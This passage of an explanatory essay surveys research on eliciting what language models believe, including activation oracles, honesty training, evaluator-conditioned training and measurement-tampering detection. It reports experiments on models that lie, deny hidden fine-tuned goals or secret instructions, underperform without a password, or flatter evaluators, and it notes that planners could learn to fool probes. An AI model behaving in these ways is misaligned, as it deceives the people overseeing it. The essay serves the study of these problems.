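A linear probe returns a number for one property that its designer chose in advance. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible tool. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer a question asked in ordinary English. An engineer could ask an oracle attached to the weather reporter, "Does the system think the gauge has jammed?"

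*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a critical review of the technique, reports that the oracles are trained on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle must supply the words before or after a given point in a text. In another 300,000 it must recover a model's instructions, and 60,000 are questions with answers. Nobody needs to know what a model believes to create these examples. The summary of *Activation Oracles* reports that the oracles still revealed goals and secret knowledge that researchers had given to models by fine-tuning. The researchers therefore already knew what to look for in those tests.

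The oracle may also answer correctly by reconstructing the text that the model has just read, or by drawing on its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found signs of both. When asked why a model had changed its mind partway through a problem, the oracle mostly repeated keywords near the point it was examining. When asked about politically censored topics in Chinese models, it drew mainly on its own training. On a logic puzzle with a crucial fact missing, it couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

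The puzzle is the closest of these to a sensor problem, because the right response was to notice missing information. With the weather reporter, an oracle might reconstruct "wind: 0.0" from the activations and answer that the system thinks the air is calm, which would only repeat the gauge reading. A useful check is to ask the same question with the activations removed, since an answer that stays the same doesn't come from the model.

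The critics found that oracles worked in narrower tasks, such as choosing among plausible reasons from a list, and they think the faults can be fixed. But an oracle answers in words, which are often vague. If it replied that the system was "fairly sure" the gauge had jammed, an engineer would have to find out how often "fairly sure" was right before using the answer in a decision.

### Asking the model itself

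The easiest way to learn what a language model believes is to ask it. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways to make the answers more honest. They defined a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it is meant to deceive. They ruled out training on labelled examples from the test situations, since people would not have such labels for facts they couldn't check.

They used five situations in which models often gave false answers, each with its own evidence that the model knew better:

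| Situation | False statements | Evidence that the model knew better |
|---|---|---|
| Implied harm | Wrong answers when the user hints at a bad purpose | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | Wrong solutions to mathematics problems without a password | With the password, it is right at least 75% of the time |
| Secret constraint | Denials that it is following an encrypted instruction | It obeys new instructions in the same code |
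| Hidden objective | Denials of a goal that it acquired through fine-tuning | Some unusual prompts draw the goal out |
| Role pressure | False claims in a role that encourages them | It answers correctly without the role |

Without any intervention, the models were honest in 27% of cases on average. Training them on unrelated examples of honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The improvement is evidence about what the models believed. The training contained no information about the test questions, so a model that started to answer them correctly must already have known the answers.

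This evidence is stronger for some situations than for others. Wang and colleagues admit that they can't be sure a model knows its own goals in the way it knows facts. The password case is also unclear, because a model might believe one thing with the password and another without it. The researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, to see whether this "user" would point out an error. It objected to 77% of wrong solutions, but also to 40% of correct ones. If half the solutions were wrong, an objection would raise the probability of an error only from 50% to 66%.

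Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own earlier statements were false. This simple method had an average AUROC of 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. It worked even on models trained to lie, but those models hadn't been trained to defend their lies when asked about them in another context. The method might work much less well on a model with more practice at keeping its lies consistent.

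The judgements were scores out of 100. Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked statements and how well a cut-off of 50 worked, but neither measure shows whether the scores were calibrated as probabilities. They also counted each response as either honest or dishonest, so their honesty rate leaves out how confident the model was. The definition by Friedl and colleagues also leaves this out.

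### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes what a system learns from imperfect feedback. The researchers add a description of the evaluator, including its weaknesses, to every training example. After training, they give the system a description of a better evaluator than any in its training and hope that the system's answers improve to match.

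In one of their two experiments, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility". During training, the prompt stated the value of s, which lay between 0.5 and 1.5. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

The model wrongly accepted 22% of the user's false answers, and its accuracy was 74%. Models trained without the descriptions or with shuffled descriptions each accepted 48%, and their accuracy was 52% and 48%, respectively. The results varied a lot between training runs. The model learned to respond to the description in six of the nine runs and stayed as agreeable as the original model in the other three.

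In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles and labelled each with its slant. When they asked for an unbiased response, 65% of the model's responses were even-handed, compared with 50% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82% before it had seen any slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. Another AI model, from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, graded the responses.

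The arithmetic test is fairly easy because training included plenty of cases that rewarded the right answer. Whenever s was below 1, telling the user about a mistake already earned more than agreeing. Asking for a suggestibility of zero continued a trend that the model had already seen. Harris and colleagues present eliciting latent knowledge as a motivation for their method, but they reasonably assumed that the model could do one-digit addition, and neither experiment measured what a model believed or how confident it was.

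A weather service could try the same thing by recording whether each training label came from the gauge alone, from two neighbouring gauges or from a technician at the station. It could then ask the reporter for the technician's verdict at stations that no technician had visited. The reporter would still be simulating an evaluator, but a better informed one. This could work very well for wind, because a technician at the station can find out whether it is blowing. It is less promising for questions that no person could settle even by being there.

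### From text to instruments

All of these experiments used text, and in nearly all of them the model had enough information to determine the right answer. For example, running the Python program shows whether the diamond is there. A jammed gauge doesn't provide enough information to settle the question, so the right belief after three zeros is 18%, no matter how capable the system is. Experiments that count every false answer as either a lie or an error have no category for such a belief.

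The benchmark's best method suits instruments because it learns from cases in which measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues think such disagreements make detecting measurement tampering easier than eliciting knowledge in general. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the forum post that announced the work, objected that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. That objection is weaker for wind speed or an aircraft's position, which several instruments can measure in different ways. But the instruments have to fail separately at least some of the time. If an aircraft's only two vanes always froze together, they would never produce a disagreement for the probe to learn from.

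The benchmark's examples are also fixed, so it doesn't test a planner that searches for failures that look convincing. If engineers used a probe's score to choose between plans, they would tend to select plans that fooled the probe.

Every method that starts from a trusted set needs some period when the instruments were right. For the drone whose operator can't interpret lidar, someone could tape-measure the objects in a few simple scenes and fit a probe to those. But the trusted records may already contain a fault. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this with image classifiers that contained a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a network misclassify any picture containing it. With clean reference pictures, three versions of a detector had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. When 5% of the reference pictures contained the same trigger, the AUROCs fell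 to between 0.88 and 0.93, while a different trigger had almost no effect. If this carries over to weather stations, an unnoticed jam in the trusted records would mainly make other jams harder to detect.

A simulated weather station would allow a more direct test than any of these experiments. Researchers could set the chances of calm and of a jam, train a network to forecast the readings, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident it should be each day. They could then fit a probe only to days when a technician had confirmed that the gauge worked, and check its output after one, two and three zeros. A probe that measured the network's belief about the wind would give roughly 0.92, 0.55 and 0.18, while one that measured the gauge's reading would stay near 1. The study of belief states in hidden Markov models came close to this, but its researchers fitted their probes to the correct probabilities,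 which nobody has for a real station.
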